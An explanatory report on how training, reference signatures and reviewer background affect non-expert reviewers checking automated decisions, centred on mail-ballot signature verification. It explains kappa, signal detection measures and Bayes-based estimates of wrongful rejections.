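# How training and reference materials affect non-expert reviewers checking automated outputs

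## What do lay reviewers check, and how is their work measured?

A lay reviewer is a person who checks whether a decision or an output is right without having professional expertise in the task. Examples include the temporary staff who check ballot signatures at election time, crowd workers who label text for machine learning, many of the moderators who review removed posts, and members of the public who rate the answers of AI systems. In many of these jobs a machine makes the first decision, and the person reviews its output or the cases it could not decide. Organisations try to improve the checking with training and reference materials. They also worry that reviewers' age, schooling or politics might affect their judgments regardless of training. Research on training and on reviewers' backgrounds comes from election administration, crowdsourcing, content moderation and experiments on AI-assisted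 decisions, and some of it concerns human checks with no machine involved.

In Washoe County, Nevada, for example, staff or software must verify the signature on a mail ballot's return envelope before the county counts the ballot. According to the Washoe County Registrar of Voters' *Automatic Signature Verification*, software compares an image of that signature with those in the voter's registration record and accepts it if the similarity clears a confidence threshold. Election staff compare the rest by eye. If at least two employees find a reasonable question about whether the voter signed, the county contacts the voter, who has until the sixth day after the election to confirm the signature. Arapahoe County, Colorado, had a similar arrangement in 2020, when its elections director told The Colorado Sun that the machine "only accepts" signatures and "never rejects" them.

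For a seasonal worker checking signatures, *training* is any instruction, practice or feedback she had before her first real envelope. In Denver in October 2020, a forensic document examiner helped teach a training class for future election judges, Colorado's name for its temporary election workers. A *job aid* is reference material that she consults while she works, such as a checklist or more of the voter's genuine signatures. *Signature Verification and Cure Process*, guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), recommends looking for older signatures at the last stage of review. It allows up to three minutes per envelope at that stage, compared with 30 seconds at the one before.

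*Instructions* tell a reviewer what to decide and by what standard. That standard can differ a great deal. CISA's guidance has a first-stage reviewer look for an almost perfect match and send on everything else, while Washoe's staff flag a ballot only on a reasonable question. The same reviewer would therefore send on a slightly shaky signature under CISA's guidance but accept it under Washoe's standard.

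*Reviewer background* means the reviewer's own characteristics, such as age, sex, race, education and politics. An *item cue* is information about the person the reviewer is judging, such as the name on the envelope, which may suggest the voter's ethnicity. If reviewers reject more envelopes with one kind of name, that is an effect of an item cue, and it could be just as large among reviewers of every background.

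The term "lay" is also imprecise. Crowd workers can be very practised at labelling, and for some tasks, such as labelling hate speech, it is unclear who would count as a professional. *Quality aspects of annotated data* (Beck, 2023), a review of research on human labelling, describes a study in which people sorted job descriptions into occupation codes. Laypeople agreed with experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another. This is encouraging, though a good check requires more than agreement.

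### Four meanings of "better"

A researcher who reports that training improved checking might mean that reviewers matched a known answer more often, agreed with one another more often, became more or less willing to flag items as wrong, or made mistakes that fell more evenly across the people they judged. Training can change any one of these without changing the others, so it helps to check which one a study measured.

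Accuracy can be measured only when the correct answers are known, and for real ballots they usually aren't. Every day, a bipartisan team in Washoe County re-examines a random sample of at least 1% of the signatures that the software accepted, and if the team rejects even one, the equipment is taken out of use. This audit measures whether people agree with the software, because the team doesn't know who actually signed. Experimenters can measure accuracy because they create the test material themselves, either by collecting genuine signatures and commissioning forgeries or by deliberately putting errors into a document.

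Even a published answer key can be wrong. Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, had crowd workers answer reading-comprehension questions from a standard benchmark, then reviewed 50 cases in which the crowd's combined answer did not fully match the official one. In eight of them, the crowd workers had correctly answered a question that the benchmark's key got wrong.

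### Agreement, and how much of it is luck

Without an answer key, researchers usually measure agreement, or how often two reviewers give the same judgment. The raw percentage overstates how well reviewers agree, because two people who flagged outputs at random would sometimes match. Chance-corrected coefficients subtract the agreement expected by chance.

*Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) includes a worked example in which two people sort 100 utterances into two categories. The same counts can be used for two reviewers sorting 100 envelopes.

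| | Reviewer 1 flags | Reviewer 1 accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer 2 flags** | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| **Reviewer 2 accepts** | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| **Total** | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The reviewers agree on 20 + 50 = 70 envelopes, so observed agreement, $A_o$, is 0.70. Now suppose each of them kept flagging at the same rate but picked the envelopes blindly. Both would flag 0.30 × 0.40 = 12% of them and both would accept 0.70 × 0.60 = 42%, for an expected agreement, $A_e$, of 0.54. The most common coefficient, Cohen's kappa, gives the share of the remaining room that the reviewers filled:

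$$\kappa = \frac{A_o - A_e}{1 - A_e} = \frac{0.70 - 0.54}{1 - 0.54} \approx 0.35$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than blind picking would produce.

The correction for chance matters most when nearly every item is fine, as is usual in checking work. Suppose two reviewers each flag five of 100 envelopes but never flag the same one. Their raw agreement is still 90%, because they both accept the other 90 envelopes. Flagging at random at the same rates would produce 90.5% agreement on average, so kappa is about −0.05.

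Kappa can also be low when raters agree on almost every item. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), raters gave the same score on 13 of 14 items, but kappa was 0.00 because nearly all the scores were identical, which made the agreement expected by chance almost complete. Gwet's AC1 calculates expected agreement differently and stays high in such cases. However, *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites a warning from the statisticians Vach and Gerke that AC1 changes the underlying model of chance rather than correcting kappa. Each coefficient depends on an assumption about what blind reviewers would do. For the table above, assuming that they would flag half of all envelopes gives a coefficient of 0.40, while pooling the two reviewers' flagging rates gives 0.34.

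Crowdsourcing studies often report Krippendorff's alpha, which equals one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It handles many reviewers and missing judgments, and crowd data usually have both. Studies also use labels such as "moderate" or "substantial" agreement, but James (2026) notes in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to these measures, that the cut-offs for the labels are not universally accepted. The safest way to compare reviewers with and without training is to use the same coefficient on the same items and report the raw percentage agreement alongside it.

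High agreement between reviewers does not show that they are accurate. Artstein and Poesio note that two observers can share a prejudice and both be wrong. Training can easily produce this result. If an instructor teaches temporary workers that a changed slant means forgery, they will all apply the false rule, kappa will rise, and more voters will get letters questioning their genuine signatures. Low agreement is more useful as a warning, and James lists unclear instructions, too little training and a subjective task among its possible causes.

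### Sensitivity and threshold

When an answer key exists, the percentage of items a reviewer judges correctly is a poor measure of her work, because it depends both on how well she tells wrong items from right ones and on how readily she flags items.

Signal detection theory measures a reviewer's ability to tell wrong items from correct ones separately from her readiness to flag items. It assumes that every item gives her some amount of evidence that it is wrong, such as how odd a signature looks to her. Wrong items look odder on average, but the two sets overlap, since some forgeries look fine and some genuine signatures look strange. She flags any item whose oddness exceeds a certain level, called her *threshold*. Her *sensitivity* is the difference in average oddness between wrong and correct items, relative to how widely each set spreads. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*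 (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) explains the arithmetic.

Let $H$ be the share of wrong items that she flags and $F$ the share of correct items that she flags. $F$ is her rate of *false rejection*. The function $z$ turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that $z(0.5) = 0$, $z(0.9) = 1.28$ and $z(0.1) = -1.28$. Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

measures sensitivity ("d-prime"), and

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,]$$

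locates the threshold. A $d'$ of zero means that the reviewer cannot tell wrong from right, and higher values mean that she can. A positive $c$ means that she is reluctant to flag and a negative $c$ that she flags readily.

Take 1,000 items, of which 50 are wrong, and two reviewers who check all of them.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong items flagged, of 50 | 40 | 45 |
| Correct items flagged, of 950 | 95 | 190 |
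| $H$ | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| $F$ | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| $d'$ | 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12 | 1.28 + 0.84 = 2.12 |
| $c$ | +0.22 | −0.22 |
| Share of all items judged correctly | 89.5% | 80.5% |

Reviewers A and B are equally good at telling wrong items from right ones, but A's percentage correct is nine points higher. A reviewer who flagged nothing would score 95%, higher than both, because 95% of the items are right.

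Suppose a supervisor tells A to flag anything that gives her the slightest doubt, and her results then match B's. She catches five more wrong items and wrongly rejects 95 more correct ones, or 19 false rejections for each extra catch. That may be worthwhile if a missed error is disastrous, but may not be if each false rejection puts an eligible voter's ballot at risk. The instructions have made her flag more items without making her any better at telling wrong items from correct ones. A reviewer with better discrimination might flag 45 wrong items and still only 95 correct ones, which gives a $d'$ of 2.56.

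Research on juries found a similar effect with no automation involved. Stanislaw and Todorov cite work from 1976 in which changing the definition of reasonable doubt that jurors heard changed their willingness to convict, but not their ability to tell guilty defendants from innocent ones. In 1949 the president of the Radiological Society of North America noted that radiologists sometimes read the same X-ray differently, and differing thresholds later turned out to be part of the reason. The remedy, which resembles ballot review in stages, was to have radiologists go through all the images flagging freely, then re-read the flagged ones more strictly.

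The share of wrong items can also shift reviewers' thresholds, even if no trainer intends it. In *The low prevalence effect in fingerprint comparison*, Growns, Dunn and colleagues (2022) asked 224 people to judge 100 pairs of fingerprints, again without automation. They randomly assigned each person a set in which either 90% or 50% of the pairs came from the same person. Where mismatches were rare, participants passed 70% of them as matches, against 45% where mismatches made up half the set. They also wrongly called fewer true matches mismatches, 13% against 29%. Sensitivity did not differ reliably between the two conditions, but reluctance to flag rose considerably, from +0.24 to +0.90 with the signs used here. (The study counts "match" as the yes response, so its $c$ fell from −0.24 to −0.90.) The effect appeared even though participants learned after every pair whether they had been right.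 A fair test of training therefore has to show trained and untrained reviewers the same mix of wrong and correct items.

Office rules also shift the threshold. Washoe County flags a ballot only if two employees doubt it. If two copies of reviewer A worked independently, both would flag 64% of the wrong items and 1% of the correct ones. The pair would have a $c$ of about +0.98, making them far more reluctant to flag items than either reviewer alone. Their joint $d'$ would rise to about 2.7, but that figure is too high because reviewers often miss the same forgeries.

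The same vocabulary helps explain *automation bias*, which Romeo and Conti (2025) describe in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* as favouring a machine's recommendation over one's own judgment even when better information contradicts it. A reviewer who accepts the machine's mistakes may be unable to see them, or may notice something odd but demand too much evidence before overruling the machine. More practice at spotting errors helps only with the first problem.

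$d'$ is independent of the threshold only if the evidence for wrong items and for correct items follows bell curves of equal spread. Checking this requires reviewers to rate their confidence on a scale instead of just answering yes or no. The precision of $d'$ also depends on the number of wrong items in the test. With 50 of them, the difference between A's 40 catches and B's 45 could easily be luck. With ten, a good reviewer may well catch them all, which makes $z(H)$ infinite and the formula unusable. A common correction is to add 0.5 to the number of flagged items and 1 to the number of items, separately for the wrong and the correct ones, before calculating the shares.

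### Equal treatment of the people judged

Reviewer A wrongly rejects 95 of 950 correct items. Suppose these items are genuine envelopes from two groups of voters, 475 from each. The 95 false rejections could be split roughly evenly between the groups, or there could be 24 in one group (5%) and 71 in the other (15%). Her overall $H$, $F$, $d'$ and $c$ would be the same in both cases, so equal treatment has to be measured separately, by counting errors for each group.

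A gap like that may arise because the reviewer reacts to an item cue, setting a lower threshold for rejection when the name looks foreign to her. It may also arise because she applies the same threshold to worse evidence. CISA's guidance lists registration signatures more than ten years old and signatures from an electronic pad as sources of poor reference images. A group of voters with more of these would have more false rejections even if the reviewer never saw a name. Experimenters can separate these causes by randomly attaching different names to the same pair of signatures. Hiding the name deals with the item cue but not with poor evidence, which calls for better reference signatures.

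### Why "matters more" is hard to test

It is hard to compare how much training and a reviewer's background matter, because an experimenter can control training in a way that nobody can control background.

Researchers can randomly assign reviewers to receive training, so if the trained group does better by more than chance would explain, they can attribute the difference to the training. They cannot randomly assign age or schooling. They can only observe a reviewer's background, or recruit so that it varies, as Pei and Jurgens did with 1,484 people whose sex, age and race matched the US population. In their reading-comprehension task, people with graduate degrees scored higher than people with only a high school education. The reason may be the degree itself, work that demands a lot of reading, or whatever led those people to graduate school. Pei and Jurgens acknowledge that their survey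 cannot test the root causes. Beck adds that crowdsourcing workers choose their own tasks, so the graduates who sign up for a labelling job are not a random sample of graduates.

Evidence on training that people chose for themselves has the same weakness. About half the participants in the fingerprint study were forensic science trainees, and they had slightly higher sensitivity than the rest, who were novices. But the trainees were also younger (21.5 years old on average, against 35), more of them were women (84% against 48%), and they were recruited through forensic science courses rather than a paid research panel. Only half of them had studied fingerprints. The results were unchanged in an extra analysis that allowed for gender, but no adjustment can replace random assignment. The difference between trainees and novices therefore mixes an effect of training with effects of age, interest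 and recruitment. Growns and colleagues did randomise the mix of pairs and the use of a strategy close to a job aid, in which participants rated the similarity of five regions of each print under a grid before deciding. The strategy produced no reliable gain.

The comparison also depends on how much training the experimenter provides, which could be ten minutes or two days. If a short video has an effect no larger than the gap between graduates and non-graduates, we learn little about the effect of a full course. Someone also has to choose which background gap to compare with the effect of training.

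Researchers often try to get round this by reporting the *share of variance explained*: of all the variation in reviewers' scores, how much goes with their background and how much with their training? It looks like a common currency. For two groups with an average gap of $\Delta$ points, where a fraction $p$ of the sample belongs to one group and scores have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the share is

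$$\frac{p(1-p)\,\Delta^2}{\sigma^2}$$

The share of variance explained by a gap between two groups depends on the groups' relative sizes. With a standard deviation of 10 points, a 5-point gap explains 0.25 × 25 / 100, or about 6% of the variance, if the groups are the same size. If one group makes up a tenth of the sample, the same gap explains 0.09 × 25 / 100, or about 2%, and if everyone comes from one group, it explains nothing. The percentage changes because the researcher recruited differently, even though no reviewer got better or worse. Since experimenters tend to split training half and half, and minority groups are by definition small, this measure makes training look more important than group membership even when the two gaps are equal.

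Test length also affects how much of the variation in scores a reviewer's background appears to explain. If reviewers average 85% correct and each judges 20 items, chance alone gives their scores a standard deviation of about 8 points. If real differences in skill add another 6, the total standard deviation is 10. With 200 items each, chance has much less effect and the total falls to about 6.5 points, so the same 5-point gap between equally sized groups now explains about 15% of the variance. A short test can therefore make the effects of both background and training look trivial.

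Plain differences depend much less on who happened to be in the sample. For example, a study can report that an hour of practice cut false rejections by a given number of points, and give the gap between two named groups of reviewers on the same items for comparison. An election office can also act on a finding in this form.

### The study that would settle it

The ideal design crosses training with reviewer background. Researchers would recruit reviewers who vary widely in traits such as age, education and politics. Within each background group, they would randomly assign reviewers to training or no training, ideally with several amounts of training, and randomise a job aid separately. Everyone would check the same items, with enough of them wrong to estimate $H$ reliably, and randomly varied cues in the items would show whether reviewers treat the people they judge alike. The results would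 show how much training helps on average, how much background groups differ without it, and whether it narrows or widens the gap between them.

Testing whether training helps one group more than another takes many reviewers. Suppose a study has 400 reviewers, half of them trained, divided equally between two backgrounds, and scores have a standard deviation of 10 points within each cell. The standard error is 1 point for the average effect of training and 2 points for the difference in that effect between the groups, so measuring the difference equally well takes four times as many people. If one group makes up only a tenth of the pool, the standard error of the difference rises to 3.3 points. Researchers running a study of ordinary size can therefore find that training works without being able to tell whether it works equally well for everyone, and a nonsignificant interaction gives them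 almost no information about that.

The design would accurately measure the gap between groups but would not explain it, so it would not show that background is a cause in the way that training is.

### When there may be no right answer

All of this assumes that some items are wrong. That holds for ballot signatures, because either the voter signed the envelope or somebody else did, even if the reviewers can't find out which. A label that rates a comment's offensiveness is different. Pei and Jurgens ran tasks of both kinds, and they object to using agreement as a stand-in for quality in every task, because that assumes a true answer exists and anyone who disagrees has made a mistake. In their offensiveness task, individual raters agreed weakly, with an alpha of 0.29, but their average ratings were fairly stable, correlating at 0.67 with the scores an earlier group of annotators gave the same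 comments.

This difference affects how to interpret an effect of background. Older reviewers who miss more forgeries than younger ones are making more errors, and training might help them. But if older reviewers find a comment more offensive, it is not obvious that anyone is in error. Training that increased agreement would do so by replacing their view with the trainer's. James similarly argues that disagreement in labelled data is not merely noise and that averaging can erase legitimate variation. A large effect of training on a contested task may therefore be a reason for concern.

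Much checking work involves both fact and judgment. Reviewers deciding whether a post breaks a platform's written rule can be wrong about what the rule says, but they can also reasonably disagree about how it applies. Checking ballot signatures involves both too. Who signed is a fact, but how much doubt should trigger a letter to the voter depends on which mistakes are more tolerable. In Nevada, state law sets that threshold, so the temporary worker doesn't have to.

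## Do training and reference signatures help election workers judge ballot signatures?

Training and reference signatures may well help election workers, but the evidence is indirect. Researchers have compared laypeople with professional handwriting examiners, and auditors have rechecked thousands of county decisions. Measuring the effect of training would require randomly assigning election workers to a class and then testing them on signatures of known origin, which neither kind of study did. Some of what the classes teach also seems more likely to make reviewers reluctant to reject signatures than to make them better at recognising false ones.

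### From the envelope to the canvassing board

In the 2020 general election, 31 states and the District of Columbia compared the signature on a mail ballot with one on file, according to the Stanford-MIT Healthy Elections Project's *Behind the Scenes of Mail Voting* (2021). Washington State is a good example because it votes entirely by mail and its Secretary of State's *Signature Verification & Compliance Tool Training Manual* contains the state's full rules.

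A worker first scans the envelope, which brings up the voter's file. That file may hold a single signature from a driver's licence or registration card, or several collected over the years, as the Los Angeles Times' *'Ripe for error'* (2020) explained. Software may make the first comparison, and in Washington a person reviews any signature it does not accept.

The first human reviewer must accept the signature unless it has "multiple, significant, and obvious discrepancies" from those on file. If she doesn't accept it, a different trained person must review it without software. If the second reviewer also finds such discrepancies, the county must notify the voter within three business days of receiving the ballot.

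The voter then has until the day before the county certifies the election to "cure" the ballot. She can send in a new signature form or prove her identity another way, such as with the last four digits of her Social Security number. If she proves her identity another way and confirms that she returned the ballot, the county must count it unless two trained people conclude beyond reasonable doubt that somebody else signed. The canvassing board makes the final decision on uncured ballots.

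Other states gave voters less protection. The Stanford-MIT Healthy Elections Project counted 29 states with some process for correcting missing or mismatched signatures in 2020. In Texas, Tennessee and several others, officials could throw out a ballot over its signature without offering the voter a chance to fix it. A first reviewer's mistake could therefore lose a voter her vote in these states, while elsewhere she could fix it with a phone call.

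### What the software adds

A few dozen US counties were using signature software in 2020, according to Marketplace's *Robots will be verifying some of our ballots. Can we trust them?* (2020). In the counties where the software checks signatures first, human reviewers see the ones it did not accept. Washington's manual does not specify whether reviewers also see a score or the features that the software found different. Even without a score, a reviewer may know that the software did not accept the signature she is checking.

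An election worker shouldn't read much into the software's failure to approve a signature. In Colorado, the software approved about 50% of signatures in Larimer County, 40% in Douglas County and only 20% in Denver, according to Reuters' *Bleary-eyed U.S. election officials turn to signature-verifying software in mail-in surge*. People therefore had to review four in five Denver signatures, nearly all of which must have been genuine. If one signature in 1,000 is invalid, and the software accepts half of the genuine ones and none of the invalid ones, only about two in 1,000 of the signatures left for review are invalid.

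Colorado law requires staff to review at least 2% of the software's approvals, and two California counties audited all of them. Such audits can find invalid signatures that the software approved, but they can't show whether people judge a signature more harshly because the software declined it.

The best-known evidence that software might increase rejections comes from California. *Signature Verification and Mail Ballots* (Arjon, Bloomgarden and colleagues, 2020), a Stanford Law School study, analysed rejection data from all 58 of the state's counties from 2004 to 2018 and included interviews with officials in 33 of them. According to VentureBeat's *Automatic signature verification software threatens to disenfranchise U.S. voters*, the study found that signature-matching systems raised the rejection rate by 1.7 percentage points, or 74%, in counties that "lacked human review". Those figures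 imply a rise from about 2.3% to 4.0%.

This result is strange if the software can only accept a signature or pass it on to staff. The counties that Reuters surveyed emphasised that staff examined every signature the software could not verify. *Signature Verification Technology* (2020), a section of the California Code of Regulations, has required a manual comparison after a software rejection since September 2020, but that rule came after the Stanford study. Some counties may have relied more heavily on the software in earlier years. Reviewers may also have deferred to it, which would be automation bias.

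Or the software may have had nothing to do with it. Counties choose whether to buy it, and the Los Angeles Times describes it as a tool of populous areas such as Los Angeles County, which have different voters and workloads from rural counties. Stanford Law School's *Your Vote, Your Signature* also reports that counties differed in envelope design, staff training and the ease of correcting a rejection. A comparison between counties with and without software reflects all of these differences unless the analysis adjusts for them, and adjusting for training is hard when a county has not been interviewed about it.

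California adopted statewide signature standards before the November 2020 election, partly on the group's recommendation. Garrett Jensen, one of the students, largely credits those rules for a dramatic fall in the state's rejection rate. He may be right, but rates also fell elsewhere. Of 23 states that reported figures, 20 had a lower rate in November 2020 than in November 2016. The Stanford-MIT Healthy Elections Project suggests voter education, fewer obstacles to mail voting and highly motivated voters as likely causes.

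### Laypeople and professional examiners

*Signature Authentication by Forensic Document Examiners* (Kam, Gummadidala and colleagues, 2001) reports the first controlled comparison of how well laypeople and professionals authenticate signatures, with no machine involved. The researchers gave 69 forensic document examiners and 50 laypeople six known signatures by one person and six questioned ones, without telling them how many of the questioned signatures were genuine.

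| | Laypeople | Professional examiners |
|---|---|---|
| Called a false signature genuine | 6.47% | 0.49% |
| Called a genuine signature false | 26.1% | 7.05% |

Both groups made more mistakes about genuine signatures than about false ones, and laypeople wrongly rejected about one genuine signature in four. Kam and colleagues paid the laypeople under three incentive schemes, which made no significant difference to their results, so lack of effort probably doesn't explain the gap.

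On the measures from the previous section, these rates give a $d'$ of about 2.2 for the laypeople and 4.1 for the examiners. Both groups leaned toward flagging signatures, with thresholds of −0.44 for the laypeople and −0.55 for the examiners. The examiners were therefore much better at telling genuine signatures from false ones, but hardly differed from the laypeople in their readiness to reject. The calculation counts a false signature as caught whenever a participant did not call it genuine, so "inconclusive" answers on false signatures get full credit.

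Forensic handwriting examiners often answer "inconclusive". In *Forensic Handwriting Examiners' Expertise for Signature Comparison*, Sita, Found and Rogers (2002) collected opinions on 150 genuine and simulated signatures. Examiners were wrong in 3.4% of their opinions and a lay control group in 19.3%, but the examiners also declined to decide significantly more often. Some of their advantage came from not guessing on hard cases. A first-stage election reviewer can also avoid guessing by passing a signature on, but the last person to review the ballot has to decide.

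Lawyers and journalists often cite this kind of research, sometimes incorrectly. Plaintiffs challenging California's signature rules wrote in their *Petition for Writ of Mandate and Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2024) that non-experts are "far more likely" to call a valid signature invalid than to identify a fraudulent one accurately. If this claim is about error rates, it contradicts the experiment by Kam and colleagues, in which laypeople rejected 26% of the genuine signatures and passed only about 6% of the false ones. The claim can still be true of the number of ballots, because genuine signatures vastly outnumber false ones.

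### Why the expert gap doesn't measure a class

The difference between 26% and 7% doesn't measure how much training would help election workers. Professional examiners train for years, while an election worker might get an afternoon. Examiners also chose the occupation and were hired for it, so they may have been better at judging handwriting before they started.

Their working conditions differ too. The Los Angeles Times reports that a professional comparison in a legal case can take hours, whereas election workers in many states may have as little as five seconds. Emily Will, a forensic document examiner in North Carolina, told the paper that she likes to have at least 20 past signatures, several of them recent. An election worker may have only one. With one reference signature and five seconds, Will would presumably lose much of her advantage despite her training.

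Sita and colleagues found no significant relationship between examiners' years of practice and their error rates. Examiners could develop most of their skill early, which would support using short courses. The profession could equally select people who are already good at judging signatures. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations because it included only qualified examiners.

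The experiments establish that signatures contain usable information that laypeople miss. So election workers could be taught something useful, but we don't know how much of it they can learn in a few hours.

### What the classes teach

Washington's manual and *Signature Verification Training* (Morrell, 2023), a course given at a conference of Colorado's county clerks, teach much the same method. Both use a forensic procedure called A.C.E., in which reviewers analyse each signature, compare them, then evaluate whether the differences matter. Jennifer Morrell, who gave the course, runs The Elections Group, a consultancy.

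Reviewers start with the signature as a whole. Morrell has them treat it like a picture and look at the style of writing, proportions, spacing, flow and slant. If these clearly agree with the reference, they accept the signature. Otherwise, they examine details such as pen lifts, loops and the strokes that begin and end a letter. Washington's rules list 11 criteria covering similar features, and the manual warns reviewers not to focus so much on details that they miss the overall signature.

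Looking at better features should raise sensitivity. A beginner might worry about a longer loop on a "y", which varies naturally within one person's writing, and ignore a difference in how the writer constructs the letter. But a list of features to inspect may not help, since a similar aid brought no reliable gain in the fingerprint experiment by Growns and colleagues.

Both courses also try to show trainees how much a signature naturally varies. Trainees sign their own name five times and swap sheets with a partner, who marks the similarities and differences. Morrell then has them imitate each other's signatures and compare the imitations with the originals. This is sensible because people who have never seen their own signature vary may take every difference as a sign of forgery. The practice should also improve sensitivity, although it may only make trainees more willing to accept any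 signature.

The rationale for extra reference signatures is clearer. Suppose a voter sometimes writes her full first name and sometimes an initial. With one reference on file, half of her genuine signatures may look wrong, while with five a reviewer can see both habits. Washington requires reviewers to compare the ballot with all the signatures in the voter's record, and Morrell brings in all the available ones at the second tier of review. Extra references should reduce false rejections without letting more false signatures through if reviewers use them to learn the voter's habits. But if reviewers accept anything that resembles any one reference, each extra signature gives a forgery another chance to match, and the main effect is to lower the threshold for accepting a signature.

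The presumption of validity only sets how much doubt staff should tolerate before rejecting a signature, so there is no reason to expect it to make forgeries easier to spot. Washington's rules require staff to presume at every stage that the voter signed, and California Secretary of State training teaches staff to interpret signature verification liberally in the voter's favour.

Washington also lists reasonable explanations for a discrepancy, including illness, age, haste, a bad writing surface and an electronic pen. For each one, the manual gives two examples where the explanation justifies accepting the signature and one, by a different writer, where it doesn't. Reviewers' sensitivity will improve if they learn to distinguish these cases. But if they remember only that haste can make a signature messy, they will accept more signatures, both genuine and forged, because almost any messy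 signature could have been written in haste.

A two-tier review makes rejection rarer, because a signature has to fail twice before the county contacts the voter. The second review can also bring in new evidence. In Morrell's second tier, bipartisan pairs compare the signature with more reference signatures, and a supervisor can help if they disagree. She also recommends that supervisors compare each verifier's acceptance rate with the normal range. That would catch someone who rejects far too many signatures, but it can also pull a good reviewer towards a bad average.

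Neither document reports a test of any of these elements. The practice material also contains far too many false signatures. Eight of the 24 worked examples in Washington's manual come from different writers, as do two of the three pairs in Morrell's first accept-or-reject exercise. In a real batch, well under one in 100 may be false. Growns and colleagues found that people were considerably more reluctant to report a mismatch when mismatches were rare, so a trainee's behaviour in the classroom may be a poor guide to how she judges real envelopes.

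### How much training staff receive, and what it achieves

Washington requires staff to take the training before they verify signatures and at least once every two years after that. The rule sets no minimum length. The manual includes a 15-minute exercise before the class and another after it, with answer keys for the trainers. It groups scores into 19 or fewer correct, 20 to 24, and 25 or more, and states that this is "not a certification exam".

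Those exercises could become useful evidence if the state collected the scores. People often do better the second time because they know what the exercise involves, so workers in some counties would have to take both exercises without a class in between. The state would also need to record errors on genuine and false signatures separately. If most of the signatures in the second set were genuine, a trainee could move from 19 to 25 correct just by accepting more signatures.

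The Los Angeles Times reported that Miami-Dade County, Florida, let only workers who had completed training and passed a test verify signatures. Of its 105 permanent election workers, 80 did this work in 2020, along with some of the 2,000 temporary staff it was hiring. The newspaper didn't give the length of the course or the pass mark. Some other counties had much lower standards. The elections director of Kent County, Michigan, described on-the-job training in which an experienced colleague shows a new one what to look for. In Franklin County, Pennsylvania, elections director Jennie Aines said her staff had no training in signature analysis.

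Election offices can reject ballots at very different rates even when their reviewers have shared training. In 2020, the Washington State Patrol typically trained county reviewers across the state, according to the Washington State Auditor's *Evaluating Washington's Ballot Rejection Rates* (2022). Yet counties rejected between 0.04% and 1.5% of ballots, excluding late arrivals. After adjusting for voters' age, race, education and income, the auditors estimated that a ballot was four to seven times more likely to be rejected in some counties than in others. Rejection for a signature mismatch was 18 times as likely in two counties as in another.

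Some of the fourfold gap in rejection rates arises after the review, when voters can cure challenged ballots. Among the ten counties that the auditors studied closely, voters cured 65% of challenged ballots in those with low rejection rates and 50% in the rest. That leaves 35% and 50% uncured, a ratio of about 1.4, which is far too small to explain the whole gap.

Different thresholds for accepting signatures probably explain more. The auditors found that counties with low rejection rates were more willing to accept less conclusive signatures. Some reviewers told the auditors they looked for at least three similarities, while others couldn't specify a number. The auditors' own team disagreed about many signatures, and so did experienced staff at the Secretary of State's office. These findings predate the 2024 manual, which may have made counties more alike, but they suggest that people who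 take the same course won't necessarily apply the same standard.

### Why most rejections can be wrong

Suppose a county receives 10,000 ballots, 100 of which carry a signature that isn't the voter's, and its reviewers perform like the laypeople in the experiment by Kam and colleagues. They would flag about 94 of the 100 invalid signatures, but they would also flag 26.1% of the 9,900 genuine ones, or 2,584 ballots. Of the 2,678 flagged signatures, 96.5% would be genuine.

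Street (2024), in *Errors and Calibration in Mail Ballot Signature Rejections*, applies this reasoning, which is Bayes' theorem, to election workers. Let $p$ be the share of signatures that are invalid, and let $H$ and $F$ be the shares of invalid and genuine signatures that reviewers reject. Then

$$P(\text{genuine} \mid \text{rejected}) = \frac{F(1-p)}{F(1-p) + Hp}$$

When $p$ is tiny, even a small $F$ applies to a very large number of genuine ballots. Good Morning America reported in 2020 on an analysis by Street, which estimated a 97% chance that a rejected signature should have counted. The table below applies the formula to three kinds of reviewer, using illustrative numbers rather than Street's.

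| Share of signatures that are invalid | Lay error rates | Expert error rates | Lay sensitivity, but only 0.5% false rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.6% wrong | 98.6% wrong | 94% wrong |
| 1% | 97% wrong | 88% wrong | 59% wrong |
| 5% | 84% wrong | 57% wrong | 22% wrong |

If one signature in 1,000 is invalid, replacing every temporary worker with a forensic examiner would barely change the share of rejections that are wrong. But it would cut the share of genuine ballots that are wrongly rejected, which is the figure that matters to voters, from about 26% to 7%.

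But the first two columns can't describe real elections, because lay reviewers would reject more than a quarter of all ballots and experts at least 7%. The actual rejection rate is roughly 1% nationwide (Shino and Smith 2026, *Validating Vote-by-Mail Ballots*), and Washington's was 0.72% in 2020, including unsigned envelopes. Second reviews and cures, which let voters fix signature problems, explain some of the difference. Election workers must also be either much better than the laypeople in the lab or much more reluctant to reject ballots.

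The last column illustrates the second possibility with hypothetical reviewers who have the same $d'$ as the laypeople but reject only 0.5% of genuine signatures. Under the usual bell-curve assumption, they would catch 34% of invalid signatures, compared with 94% for the laypeople. A county could therefore lower its rejection rate to a plausible level without its reviewers getting better at judging handwriting, but it would miss about two-thirds of invalid signatures.

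However skilled reviewers are, they can't correctly reject more invalid signatures than exist. If a county rejects 0.7% of ballots for mismatched signatures and only 0.1% are invalid, at least six in seven rejections must be wrong. If 0.5% are invalid, the minimum falls to two in seven. The argument therefore depends heavily on the share of ballots with invalid signatures, $p$, which nobody observes directly.

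*Bureaucratic Bias or Voter Side Factors* (2026) cites Street for the claim that more than 80% of rejected signatures are valid, and estimates that Washington wrongly rejected over 100,000 ballots between 2019 and 2024. The paper reached that total by applying an estimated error rate to the state's rejections, not by checking who had signed each envelope.

Vicky Dalton, the auditor of Spokane County, told The Spokesman-Review that a lot of the rejected ballots "aren't from the registered voter". These ballots aren't necessarily fraudulent. The Washington State Auditor gives the example of someone who accidentally signs a roommate's or relative's envelope. If household mix-ups are much more common than forgery, $p$ is higher than the rarity of voter fraud would suggest. Mistaken signatures may also be easier to spot than the imitations used in experiments, because the signer wasn't trying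 to copy the voter's signature.

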